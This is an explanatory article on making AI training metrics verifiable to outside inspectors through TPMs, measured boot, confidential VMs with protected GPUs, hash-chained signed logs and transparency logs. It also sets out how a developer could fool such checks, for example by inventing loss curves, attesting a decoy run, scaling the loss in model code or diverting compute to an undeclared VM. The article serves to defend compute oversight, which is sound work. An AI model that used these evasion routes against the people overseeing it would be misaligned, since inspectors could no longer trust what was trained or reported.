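# Binding training metrics to attested accelerator hardware

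## Training metrics, attestation and who has to be trusted

Training metrics are numbers that a machine-learning program reports as it runs. They include the loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers, the reward, which scores an agent's behaviour in reinforcement learning, and dozens of others, such as the size of the gradients that update the model's weights. Engineers use them to see whether a run is going well. People who work on AI governance think an outside inspector might also use them to learn what a developer trained and how. Attestation is a computer security technique in which a chip signs a statement about the software on a machine, and someone far away can check the signature. Binding metrics to attested hardware means having a chip sign a loss or reward value close to where it is computed, so that the developer cannot invent one afterwards.

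Suppose a rule requires developers to disclose any reinforcement learning that produces autonomous agents, and an inspector comes to check one declared run. The developer hands over two curves, which show the loss falling from 3.1 to 1.9 and the reward rising from 0.1 to 0.7 over 40,000 steps. Both may be genuine, but the file behind them is a short table of names and numbers, and a person with a spreadsheet could make a convincing one in an afternoon without a GPU. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, criticize the same weakness in academic machine learning, where every claim "rests initially on trust in the trainer". An inspector is in a worse position than a reader of papers, because the developer may have a motive to hide a forbidden run or to claim that a small run accounts for a month of heavy computing.

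### From the GPU to the log

A value on the loss curve, such as 2.31 at step 4,000, starts on the GPU, which runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the words that actually came next, and averages the errors into a single number in its own memory. The developer wrote the program that the GPU runs, so they can produce a false value without tampering with the chip. The program can calculate the average correctly but use unusually easy text or a different model.

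(Reward values often start elsewhere. When a developer trains a coding agent, the score may come from an ordinary script on the CPU that counts how many tests the agent's code passes. There is then no GPU value to sign in the first place.)

Next, the training script reads the number, and the driver copies it into host memory over the PCIe bus, which links the GPU to the rest of the server. On an ordinary server, anyone with administrator rights can read and change that memory. They would rarely need to, because the number is now a variable in a script that the developer controls. One extra line can multiply it by 0.9 or replace it with an entry from a prepared table.

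The script passes the variable to a logging library. The source code of torchtune, a library from the PyTorch project, includes a logger that takes a name and a number and writes them to a text file. The call does not record where the number came from. The documentation for Weights & Biases (W&B), a popular service for tracking training runs, includes an example script in *Import and export data* that draws random integers, divides them by 1,000 and logs the results as "loss", producing a record with the same form as one from a real run.

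The last stage is the tracking server. According to W&B's *Overview*, the library saves the data in a local folder and then copies it to the company's cloud or to a private server, which the developer may well administer. The logging call makes it slightly harder to alter the history, because it writes only to the current step and the next one and so cannot go back and change step 4,000. But W&B's documentation also shows how to set the accuracy in a finished run's summary to 0.9, and a developer who wants a different history can log a new run from scratch. In MLflow, another tracking tool, a client can change a run's name, status and end time after the fact, according to Databricks' *Update* page. These features are there for convenience, since researchers often mislabel runs and need to fix them. Neither tool was designed to produce evidence against its users.

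Hardware telemetry works in much the same way. W&B collects GPU utilisation automatically, but through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that runs on the host.

A signature protects a number from changes only after it is signed. If the tracking server signed whatever it received, the developer could not alter a training curve later but could still send the server an invented one. The signing therefore has to happen closer to the GPU, in a component that the developer cannot easily reprogram.

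### Roots of trust, measurements and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of a training script changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different script with the same hash. A *measurement* is a hash that a machine computes of firmware, software or configuration as it loads. An inspector can hash the approved script on a laptop and compare the result, the reference value, with the measurement from the developer's server.

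Something has to take the first measurement, and no earlier component measures that one. coreboot's *Measured Boot*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, calls it the core root of trust for measurement. The Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for attestation, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, uses *root of trust* more broadly, for the components that somebody must vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them. A secret key that the manufacturer fuses into a CPU is the standard example. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the key. Without that certificate, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a checker learns only that some key signed the hash. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is any area of a chip that the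 hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.)

*Measured boot* extends trust from the root to the rest of the software, one stage at a time. Each stage measures the next by hashing it, then starts it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures and starts the bootloader, which then measures and starts the operating system's kernel. If the developer has tampered with the kernel, a record of the altered kernel exists before it runs.

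On many servers the record is kept in registers in a TPM, a small security chip. Software can only *extend* these registers, not set them to a value of its choice. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) describes extending as joining the old register value to the new hash and hashing the result.

new register = H(old register ‖ new measurement)

Suppose the register starts at *R*₀, all zeros. The firmware measures the bootloader as *m*₁, and the register becomes *R*₁ = H(*R*₀ ‖ *m*₁). The bootloader then measures the kernel as *m*₂, and the register becomes *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂). If a developer boots a modified kernel, the register ends up with a different value. Each further extension hashes that wrong value, so the developer can't get back to *R*₂ without breaking the hash function. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the final value. Because that value doesn't show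 what was loaded, the machine also keeps a list called an event log. A checker replays the log through the extend rule and checks whether the result matches the value in the TPM. *Measured Boot and Event Log across TF-A / OP-TEE / U-Boot / Linux* (2024) describes Linux doing this.

One could extend a register with loss values in the same way, step by step, and any later edit to the log would break the hash chain. But the TPM would accept a loss of 0.31 or 2.31 without checking which was correct. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM collects nothing itself and depends on another component to supply its data. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, states that a TPM "by itself cannot guarantee that the data presented to it is correct".

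*Remote attestation* delivers a machine's measurements to the inspector. The inspector sends a nonce, a random number never used before. The machine signs its measurements together with the nonce and returns them, and the inspector checks the signature, the certificate behind the key, the nonce and the measurements. The nonce prevents the developer from replaying an old signed response, but it shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older than the signature. This is a serious gap for training metrics, because a developer could feed in last month's training curve and get a fresh signature on it today.

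A *confidential virtual machine* protects its memory from the host. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer, and the hypervisor, the software that runs several of them on one server, can normally read all their memory. Under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts a VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot reach, so an administrator who dumps the server's memory finds ciphertext instead of the training metrics. The host still creates the VM and loads its firmware, kernel and start-up options. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* therefore treats all of these as untrusted until attestation confirms them. The VM's attestation quote also has room for 64 bytes that the software inside fills in, which is enough for the hash of a loss curve but not for the curve itself.

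The GPU computes the loss, however, and the CPU's encryption does not cover the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a *GPU confidential mode* that blocks the host from the GPU's memory and encrypts data passing between the GPU and the VM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that in newer accelerators generally, this encrypted link ends inside the confidential VM rather than in the host's operating system. The loss value of 2.31 therefore crosses the PCIe bus as ciphertext. The GPU also has its own key and an attestation report on its firmware and settings, which a verifier can check alongside the CPU's quote, as in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the H100's version of confidential computing as the most relevant for AI governance at present, because the protected environment is on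 the accelerator itself.

### Four claims a signature might support

The inspector receives a record containing "step 4,000, loss 2.31" with a valid signature. The signature might support a claim about which key signed the record, which software ran, which machine it ran on, or whether 2.31 is the true loss for the run in question. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal, and it is easy to infer too much from the signature.

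An inspector can verify mathematically which key produced a signature, but this means little until they know who could use the key. If the key is stored in a file on the developer's disk, the signature is the developer's.

Measurements are meant to show which software ran, provided they cover everything that could affect the reported metric. Gloria Z considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely failure. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can change what a program does without changing its hash. For example, a training script might read its dataset's location from an unmeasured configuration file. Somebody also needs to have read the code behind the hash. The Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash becomes meaningful only when tied to something real, like an audit.

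The manufacturer's certificate shows that a genuine chip of a certain make produced the signature, but the chip could be in another building. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, and so needs a list of particular devices. An inspector who cares about particular racks of GPUs also needs such a list, and some way of matching it to the hardware in the room.

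The remaining problem is whether the reported number is true. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes good progress on a related problem, which is checking a developer's claim to run an AI agent behind a public guardrail, a program that screens the agent's answers. The guardrail runs in a protected environment, and each answer comes with a signed document containing the hash of the guardrail program and a joint hash of the question and the answer. To simulate a dishonest developer, the researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every case.

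The user in that experiment can see both the question and the answer, and can recompute the hash. An inspector given a loss of 2.31 usually has neither the batch of data nor the model's weights at step 4,000, and so cannot recompute the loss. The inspector must rely on what the measured program does with its inputs, and on the attested run being the one that matters. A developer could attest a decoy run, with correct measurements and real loss values, while the run the inspector cares about happens elsewhere. Jin and colleagues similarly ask that nobody advertise a proof of guardrail from their system as a proof of safety, because a developer can prove that the guardrail ran and still have found a prompt that gets past it.

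### When the operator is the party under inspection

Confidential computing was a response to a different worry, that the operator of a computer could see a tenant's data. For example, a hospital (the tenant) rents servers from a cloud company (the operator) and does not want the company's staff to see its patients' records. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes the goal as reducing the ability of a platform's owner or operator to access the data and code inside, enough that trying is no longer worthwhile. It concedes that a nation state may judge differently whether it is worthwhile.

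In that arrangement the tenant, here the hospital, wrote the code, checks the attestation, and suffers if something goes wrong, so nobody has any reason to ask whether the program was written to mislead it.

The parties have different roles when the evidence is a training log. The developer writes the training code, which makes it the tenant, and often owns the servers, which makes it the operator too. The inspector is neither. Governance researchers accordingly treat the developer or operator as the suspect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer attests and the regulator verifies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies electricity meters as a check on data centres. The monitored operator controls the workload, the number formats and the chips' clock speeds. The study has to assume that the declared computation really ran, because a meter cannot confirm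 it. Liu and Sharma assume an adversary who controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage.

MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft for a framework on continuous attestation in the cloud, treats the host as an adversary with full control of the hypervisor, the network and the disks. Several of its assumptions fail when the tenant is the developer and the developer is the suspect. It takes the tenant's policy as the "source of truth" for how the application should behave, and it leaves physical attacks to the cloud provider's own security staff, who in this case work for the suspect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for research into tamper-proofing against actors who have the hardware to themselves. MITRE also excludes attacks that change a valid value in a program's memory without running new code,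 on the grounds that good software should prevent them. Overwriting a loss value is such an attack. The draft does list malicious insiders at the tenant, but it means employees who break the organisation's rules, and it never treats the organisation itself as the adversary.

Encryption between the VM and the host also protects less when one party controls both. Reshetova and Bilbao list ways a hostile host might feed crafted inputs to a confidential VM, such as a false time of day. A tenant who fears the host will write code that resists such inputs, but a developer who controls both could write a training program that opens a network port and logs whatever number arrives there as the loss. The memory encryption would still work as designed, and the attestation quote would be genuine.

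The measurement makes the idea workable, to the extent that anything does. If the inspector or someone they trust has read the program, and the hash matches, then the program contains no such port, and the memory encryption keeps the developer's administrators from patching one in after launch. The hardware now protects a program that the inspector has approved from the owner of the machine, which puts the inspector in something like the hospital's position. The same hardware can therefore serve the new purpose, but only for code that an outsider has reviewed.

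That condition is hard to meet because training code is large, changes from week to week, and is often a trade secret. Reviewing only a small logging agent would take less work, but the agent would then, like the TPM, sign whatever it receives from the unreviewed code. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, judges confidential computing insufficient on its own to secure an entire system, even for the customers it was meant for. There is also little experience with using it for governance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software group. The pilot is encouraging, but testing a finished model is a smaller job than monitoring a training run for months.

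An attestation quote describes one confidential VM, and the hypervisor can start a second one without the inspector's knowledge. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator diverts 1 per cent of that capacity, the hidden computation reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The inspector could meanwhile hold valid signatures on every loss value from the other 99 per cent.

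## The case for signing metrics inside a confidential virtual machine

Attestation could make the log of a declared training run much harder to fake, though it cannot reveal a VM that the developer never declares. In the most ambitious proposal, the training program and the logging agent run in one confidential VM attached to a GPU in confidential mode, and an outside party checks the attestation reports of the VM and the GPU before training starts. The logging agent signs each loss with a key that exists only in the VM's memory, so even someone with full administrator rights over the server could not access a loss value after it leaves the GPU and before it is signed.

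The developer also has a reason to accept this arrangement, because the inspector receives only hashes, scores and signatures, so the weights and training data can stay in the VM. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists some claims a developer might prove to a regulator this way: that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, that a prohibited dataset was not used in training, or that total compute was below a threshold.

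*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the GPU should be inside the protected area. The paper studies differentially private training, which adds noise to a model's gradients so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes the model worse, so a company may be tempted to leave it out secretly. If a confidential VM adds the noise but receives its gradients from an ordinary GPU, it cannot verify that they came from the declared model and data. The company could train a second, non-private model on the side and send gradients that steer the declared model towards it. A loss value from an ordinary GPU would be just as unreliable.

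Doing all the work on the CPU would close the gap, but in their tests it slowed language-model training by a factor of 8.0 to 9.2. They instead have the confidential VM recompute a random sample of the ordinary GPU's work, which adds 4.4 to 14.9 per cent overhead. A GPU in confidential mode avoids this choice because the GPU itself is protected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs release their session encryption keys only after attestation succeeds. The encryption also covers the links between GPUs in one server, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described this as unsupported in April 2026.

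### From Laminator to PAL\*M

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make model cards checkable. A model card is a short document describing a model's training data, settings and test results, which readers normally have to take on trust. Laminator runs the training or testing inside an SGX enclave, an older Intel technology that shields part of one program's memory instead of a whole VM. A Python script hashes the inputs and outputs, and the CPU signs those hashes together with a hash of the enclave's code. The verifier keeps a list of approved enclaves and the kind of statement each may make, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy cannot certify where a dataset came from.

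This added at most 0.32 per cent to training time, but an enclave can compute only on the CPU. A text classifier with fewer than two million parameters took 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews.

PAL\*M is the successor for large language models, from a group at Waterloo, Aalto and KTH that includes three of the same researchers. It runs in an Intel TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Chantasantitam and colleagues specify what the VM must hash for each kind of job.

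| Job | Inputs hashed | Output hashed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Architecture, training configuration, tokenizer, training data | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning | Starting model, tokenizer, configuration, type of optimisation and, where the job uses them, an adapter and a dataset | Fine-tuned model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test data | Score |

(A tokenizer splits text into the units that a model reads. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model alone.)

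The results reach the CPU's signed quote in several steps. When the VM launches, the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs, measures its software image. Somebody then sends a request that names the job and includes a challenge, such as a nonce or a timestamp. The PAL\*M program inside the VM loads and hashes the inputs, does the job, and hashes the output. It combines the name of the job, the challenge and all the hashes, and passes them to the TDX module as the data to go in the report. (In practice a hash of the list has to stand in for it, to fit the quote's 64-byte field.)

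The CPU then computes a message authentication code, a checksum that requires a secret key inside the chip, over the report data and the measurement of the VM. The hypervisor passes the report to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program in its own protected memory. The developer may control the hypervisor, but the quoting enclave verifies the checksum before it signs the quote, so it will detect any change the hypervisor makes to the report.

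The inspector first runs the usual attestation checks, including whether the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and then checks the hashes of the data and the model. The inspector can also link a training quote to an evaluation quote if the output hash in the first equals the model hash in the second, which shows that the score belongs to the model that training run produced.

### Hashing data that arrives in random order

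Training data is often too large for the VM's protected memory. The Pile, a text dataset, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Training libraries therefore leave the data on the host's disk and read each record when they need it. If the VM hashed the whole dataset at the start and read it again during training, the developer could swap records between the two reads.

PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment the VM reads it. An ordinary hash chain would not work here, because training programs shuffle their data and every shuffle would give a different final value, so no published reference value could match. The solution is a *multiset hash*, which gives the same result in any order:

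MSH(*M*) = ∏ *h*(*b*)^(*M_b*) in GF(*q*)

Here *M* is the collection of records, *h* turns a record *b* into a number, and *M_b* is how many times *b* occurs. PAL\*M uses a prime *q*, so working in GF(*q*) means multiplying the numbers together and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*. Before hashing, the VM joins each record to its position in the dataset, so the host cannot answer a request for record 3 with record 1.

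Suppose *q* is 101 and a dataset has three records whose hashes are 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by *q*. If the VM reads the third record first, then the first, then the second, it gets 30 × 7 = 210, which leaves 8, and then 8 × 12 = 96 again. If the host replaces the second record with one that hashes to 13, the product is 2,730 and the remainder is 3. If the host could serve the first record twice and withhold the third, the product would be 7² × 12 = 588, which leaves 83. With a prime this small, a cheating host could soon find a substitute record that brings the remainder back to 96. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

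The method requires the run to read every record exactly once. Jobs that use only part of a dataset need a Merkle tree instead, which is slower. The final value also does not depend on the order of the records, so the quote does not show which ones were in the batch at, for example, step 4,000. An inspector who wanted to recompute the loss at that step would not know which records to use.

### What the measurement costs

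Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on the BookCorpus collection of books. With the data on disk, the run took 401.2 minutes without measurement and 425.0 minutes with it. The multiset hash accounted for nearly all of the extra 24 minutes. Producing the CPU's quote and the GPU's report took about one second. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, a single ordinary hash was enough, and the total overhead was about three seconds in a run of nearly seven hours.

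Hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the VM does with it, so the relative overhead depends on how much work follows. GPT-2 spends 43 milliseconds on each training record. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, spends 311 milliseconds per record when fine-tuning, and hashing lengthened that job from 258.1 to 261.7 minutes. The relative overhead is larger for jobs that do less work per record. Testing the same model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, went from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes, and preparing a sample of BookCorpus for training went from 236 to 379 seconds. In a further test, a faster multiset hash built on elliptic curves roughly halved the hashing time. For large models, the added time therefore seems too small to be a serious objection to measurement.

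However, the baseline in all of these comparisons also ran in a confidential VM, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential mode itself, including slower data transfer between CPU and GPU. They also come from a machine with one GPU. The researchers think each machine in a cluster could attest its own share of the data, with the multiset hashes multiplied together at the end, but they leave that to future work.

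### What the formal proof covers

The researchers also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The user writes each party's steps as rules, and Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that violates a stated goal. It assumes that hashes and signatures are unbreakable, but that the attacker can read, block, change and invent any message on an untrusted channel. Here, those channels run through the hypervisor, the disk and the network.

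The formal analysis covers four versions of PAL\*M, with the data in memory or on disk and the outputs public or secret. In all four, Tamarin proved that the signing keys stay secret and that a verifier accepts a quote only if the quoting enclave signed it after checking the CPU's checksum. It also proved that the software image in an accepted quote is one that the machine launched, and that the reported output is the result of the named job on the named inputs. The slowest version took 89 seconds to prove.

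Tamarin could not handle the fact that equal multiset hashes imply the same records, so the researchers supplied it as an assumption and proved it by hand. A correct dataset has exactly one record at each position. If the host inserts a wrong record and the hash still matches, the host has found two different collections with the same hash, which the large prime is meant to prevent.

This is good evidence about the messages, where protocols of this kind often fail, but not about the training code. The model represents a whole training run as one abstract function from inputs to an output, and the VM and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so it would not reveal a bug in the hashing script or a deliberately misleading training script. PAL\*M does allow for the possibility that the party running the machine may lie, which suits the case of a developer under inspection. But, like MITRE's draft,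 it leaves out physical attacks on the chips.

### A commercial relative

EQTY Lab sells a related system called Verifiable Compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) summarises the company's white paper without independently testing its claims. According to the summary, keys in the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, and a session key then signs any code or data that it loads later for training. An auditor who receives detailed logs, with all of the software and data, can check them against the signatures. The summary describes signatures on the inputs to a training run but does not mention signatures on the loss or reward values that the run produces.

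Petrie and Aarne are fairly positive about the approach. It needs no new chips, so regulators could use it soon, at first by having auditors read the logs. Later, software inside the VM might check a log against a rule and sign a certificate that the run passed, so the developer would not have to show the log to anyone. They think the security may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They are less confident about treaties between states, and would want more trusted hardware to replace it eventually.

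### Who signs a loss curve?

PAL\*M signs the configuration, the data, the final model and the evaluation scores, but not the loss at any training step. A developer could therefore present a genuine PAL\*M quote with an invented loss curve. The quote could contradict the curve only at its end, if an attested evaluation of the final model gave a different loss.

PAL\*M could produce a coarse curve without modification. The developer would split a run of 10,000 steps into 20 segments and attest each as a separate fine-tuning job. Each later segment's starting model would have the same hash as the previous segment's final model. Attested evaluations of the 20 final models would supply 20 signed points. These evaluations would add 2.6 hours at about 8 minutes each, the time for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. But PAL\*M does not hash the optimiser's internal state, the running averages that training algorithms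 keep from step to step. Each later segment would therefore have to start with a fresh optimiser, which disturbs training, or load the old state from an unmeasured file.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, an academic research tool that signs loss readings to help reviewers tell whether the numbers in a paper came from a real experiment. The researcher types a short prefix before the usual training command. K-Veritas then captures everything the script prints, picks out the metrics, hashes the source files, and samples CPU and GPU activity every second. At the end, it hashes the whole record and sends the hash to a remote service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. One public record covers a 15-million-parameter language model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes on a consumer GPU.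 It contains eight readings each of training and validation loss, the last at step 14,000, and 7,200 samples of hardware telemetry.

However, K-Veritas is software running on the researcher's own machine, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system could feed it false readings. A script could also print invented losses. They reply that the script would need to keep the GPU convincingly busy, which would take most of the work of real research. This is a fair answer for academic fraud, but a developer hiding a forbidden training run already has real computation to keep the GPU busy, and could monitor that run with K-Veritas while printing a harmless loss curve. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware attestation next.

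Two other systems solve parts of this problem. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses writes a signed record at every training step and slows a 2-billion-parameter model by a factor of at most 1.19. The records contain fingerprints of the weights, optimiser state and data, but not the loss. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that the trainer is assumed to be unable to reverse-engineer, though a strongly motivated developer with months to spare might succeed. For reinforcement learning, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash-chained ledger of every action, reward and weight update in two small environments. A verifier can replay each action from its recorded starting seed and check that it produces the same reward. The audit does not show that the program writing the ledger recorded the run accurately.

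### A construction: the run key and the signed log

Putting these parts inside a confidential VM would produce a signed loss curve. The design below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

When the confidential VM starts, the logging agent generates a new key pair, the run key, and keeps the private half in protected memory. It hashes the public half together with the inspector's nonce, the GPU's attestation report, and a manifest containing the hashes of the configuration, the starting weights and the dataset. The 32-byte result fits in the 64-byte field of the CPU's quote. The inspector checks the quote once for the whole 10,000-step run. Any later signature that verifies under the run key must then have come from that VM, unless the key has leaked.

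At each step *t*, the agent writes a record *r_t* with the step number, the loss, the gradient norm and a hash of the batch. It also updates a running hash, starting from *c*₀, the hash of the quote:

*c_t* = H(*c*_(*t*−1) ‖ *r_t*)

This is the rule by which a TPM extends a register, except that the agent takes each loss directly from a measured training program in the same VM. Every 100 steps the agent signs the current value:

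*s_t* = Sign(run key, *t* ‖ *c_t*)

The finished log has 10,000 records and 100 signatures. The developer can store it on an ordinary disk because the agent keeps the latest *c_t* in protected memory and never reads the old records back.

A month later, the developer changes the loss at step 4,000 from 2.31 to 1.95. The inspector recomputes the chain from the edited file and checks each signature against the result. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

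| Step | Chain value when signed | Chain value from the edited file | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 5e1a | 5e1a | Valid |
| 4,000 | 91c4 | 0b7f | Fails |
| 4,100 | a83d | 27e9 | Fails |
| 10,000 | d230 | 68ae | Fails |

The 39 signatures up to step 3,900 still verify and the other 61 fail, so the inspector also learns that the edit lies somewhere after step 3,900 and no later than step 4,000. To repair the log, the developer would need 61 new signatures from a key that vanished when the VM shut down. They could launch the same approved software again and get a new run key, but that software signs only the losses it computes, so they would have to carry out another real run. (Whether that run is the one the inspector cares about is a separate problem.)

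Duddu and colleagues suggested the same arrangement of keys in Laminator to save time. Signing one answer from a small classifier with the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while their fastest classifier produced its answer in less than a millisecond. They proposed creating a key pair when the enclave starts, attesting it once, and signing each answer with that key in software. Each software signature took 0.18 to 4.84 milliseconds. At 4.84 milliseconds each, the 100 signatures in the example would take about half a second. A full attestation at every step would take nearly three hours at PAL\*M's rate of about one second each.

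### Missing endings, restarts and stolen keys

A hash chain protects the records in it, but it doesn't show whether later records were deleted. The developer could delete everything after step 8,000, hand over a log with 80 valid signatures, and claim the run ended there. A closing record would help when a run finishes normally. But a confidential VM does not guarantee that its software keeps running, and the host can switch it off at any time, so a log without a closing record might be the result of an ordinary crash.

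Restarts cause more trouble, because long training runs often crash and resume from a saved copy of the model. The new VM will have a new run key. Its first record can link the two logs by including the old log's last signed chain value and the saved model's hash. But the developer could resume five times from step 3,900, get valid signatures for all five continuations, and show the inspector only the one whose curve looks least suspicious.

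The remedy is to publish each signed value immediately, somewhere the developer cannot revise it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes transparency logs, which are public records that accept new entries but don't let anyone remove old ones without being noticed. Readers compare their copies, or independent witnesses watch the log, to catch an operator who shows different histories to different people. If the agent publishes its chain value every 100 steps and the inspector requires an entry before each restart, five continuations from the same point leave five entries. K-Veritas similarly registers every run with its signing service, including failed and interrupted ones. The log entries contain only hashes, but their timing shows roughly how fast the run is going, which some developers may not want to share. Publication also works only if every run has to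 use the log, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* points out about transparency logs in general.

Anyone who stole the run key could rewrite the log from step 1. Liu and Sharma's design limits this damage and would be easy to adopt. Each key signs one record, which also contains the public key for the next record. The program then hashes the current private key to derive the next one and discards the old key. A thief who extracts the key at step 6,000 can forge later records but cannot recover the key for step 4,000. If the honest values up to step 6,000 are already public, that part of the curve is safe from forgery.

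### Rewards, and the code that someone has to read

For a reward curve, each record needs more than a number and a hash of the batch. Following the scheme in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, it could also include the starting seed, the agent's actions, and the resulting state and reward. A confidential VM has an advantage over methods that monitor only the GPU, because the script that scores a coding agent runs on the CPU and can be part of the same measured software. However, large training runs often test the agent's code in sandboxes on other servers. Those servers would need attestation too, because the logging agent would sign whatever test results they returned.

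The scheme still relies on somebody having read the training program. PAL\*M suggests making this more manageable by keeping one approved training program fixed and letting the developer vary the architecture, configuration and data as hashed inputs. The reviewer then reads the program once instead of every week. This works well if the architecture is a list of settings, such as the number of layers. If the architecture is a file of Python code, as it often is in research, it can do anything Python can.

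For example, a developer could write a model that returns 0.9 times its true loss. With Adam, a very common optimiser, the model would learn much as before, because Adam rescales the gradients in a way that almost cancels a constant factor. The hashes would all be correct, but every point on the signed curve would be 10 per cent too low. A reviewer who read only the training loop and the logging agent would miss the factor, which is visible in the loss function.

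Even a perfect design would work on only some of the world's AI chips. Ge and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's A100 and V100 have no confidential mode, and that data centres are slow to replace expensive GPUs.

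## The case for TPMs and spot checks on ordinary GPU servers

Servers whose GPUs have no confidential mode usually have a TPM, which can record what logging software the server loaded. An inspector can also recompute a few randomly chosen training steps to check whether the GPU did the declared work. This evidence is weaker than a signature from inside a confidential VM with its own protected GPU, but inspectors could start collecting it on hardware that developers already own.

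### A logging agent with a TPM key

All the parts of such an agent already exist. Measured boot records hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel in the TPM's first ten registers. The Linux kernel can then measure files through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* page, the kernel hashes a file when a program first opens it, if the measurement policy covers that file. It then adds the hash to an event log and extends register 10. The log's first entry is a hash of the ten boot registers, which ties the log to the earlier boot measurements. If the developer has rewritten the logging agent, IMA records a hash that doesn't match the expected one before the agent signs anything.

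The agent also needs a signing key. The TPM can generate one and keep the private half inside the chip, so the developer cannot copy it to a laptop and sign an invented curve there. The key can carry a policy that ties its use to particular register values, using a command that Arch Linux's *tpm2_policypcr(1)* manual page describes. An example in pkg.go.dev's *tpm-sign* documentation shows the effect. The user creates a key tied to registers 0 and 16 and signs a line of text with it. After the user extends register 16 with a new measurement, a second attempt to sign fails because the register no longer matches. (Register 16 is for testing, and software can reset it. Resetting the boot registers takes a restart.)

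A key tied to register 10, where the agent's own hash goes, would soon stop working, because that register changes whenever a program opens a new measured file. It is better to put the agent on a read-only disk image. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* page (an AMI is a disk image for starting a rented server) recommends dm-verity, a Linux feature that stores a hash of the filesystem in the kernel's command line. If the boot measurements include that command line, they also cover the agent, and they stay the same while the server runs.

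The agent can then work much like the one in a confidential VM, with the TPM signing the agent's hash chain every 100 steps. The inspector gets the log, the register values signed together with a fresh nonce, and a signed statement from the TPM that the key is in the chip and has the right policy.

A developer can rent much of this today. AWS (2025) made TPM-based attestation generally available on its cloud servers, including those with GPUs and AI chips. *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists GPU machines from the G4dn, which has a 2018 T4, to the recent P6-B300, but not the P4d, which has A100s. The TPM is virtual, and its root of trust is AWS's own Nitro system, according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. That helps when the developer is only a customer, because a different company controls the evidence. There is no such separation when the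 developer owns the data centre, and some virtual TPMs rely on a CPU attestation report that a determined owner might forge.

### What the TPM's signature is worth

If every check passes, the inspector knows which software the server loaded. According to the IMA documentation, a verifier can use the event log to detect unapproved programs, outdated versions of approved ones, and files with unexpected names. This rules out the easiest fraud, which is to rewrite the logging agent.

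The signature does not show that the developer left the software unchanged afterwards. The IMA documentation puts changes to a program's memory after loading outside its threat model, and AWS's measurements describe the server as it was at boot. A developer with root access, meaning full administrator rights, could also leave the agent untouched and use a second program to submit a false loss for signing, because the TPM checks its registers but not which program sent the request. IMA might record the second program's file, but if the developer typed the code straight into an approved Python interpreter, there would be no new file to record.

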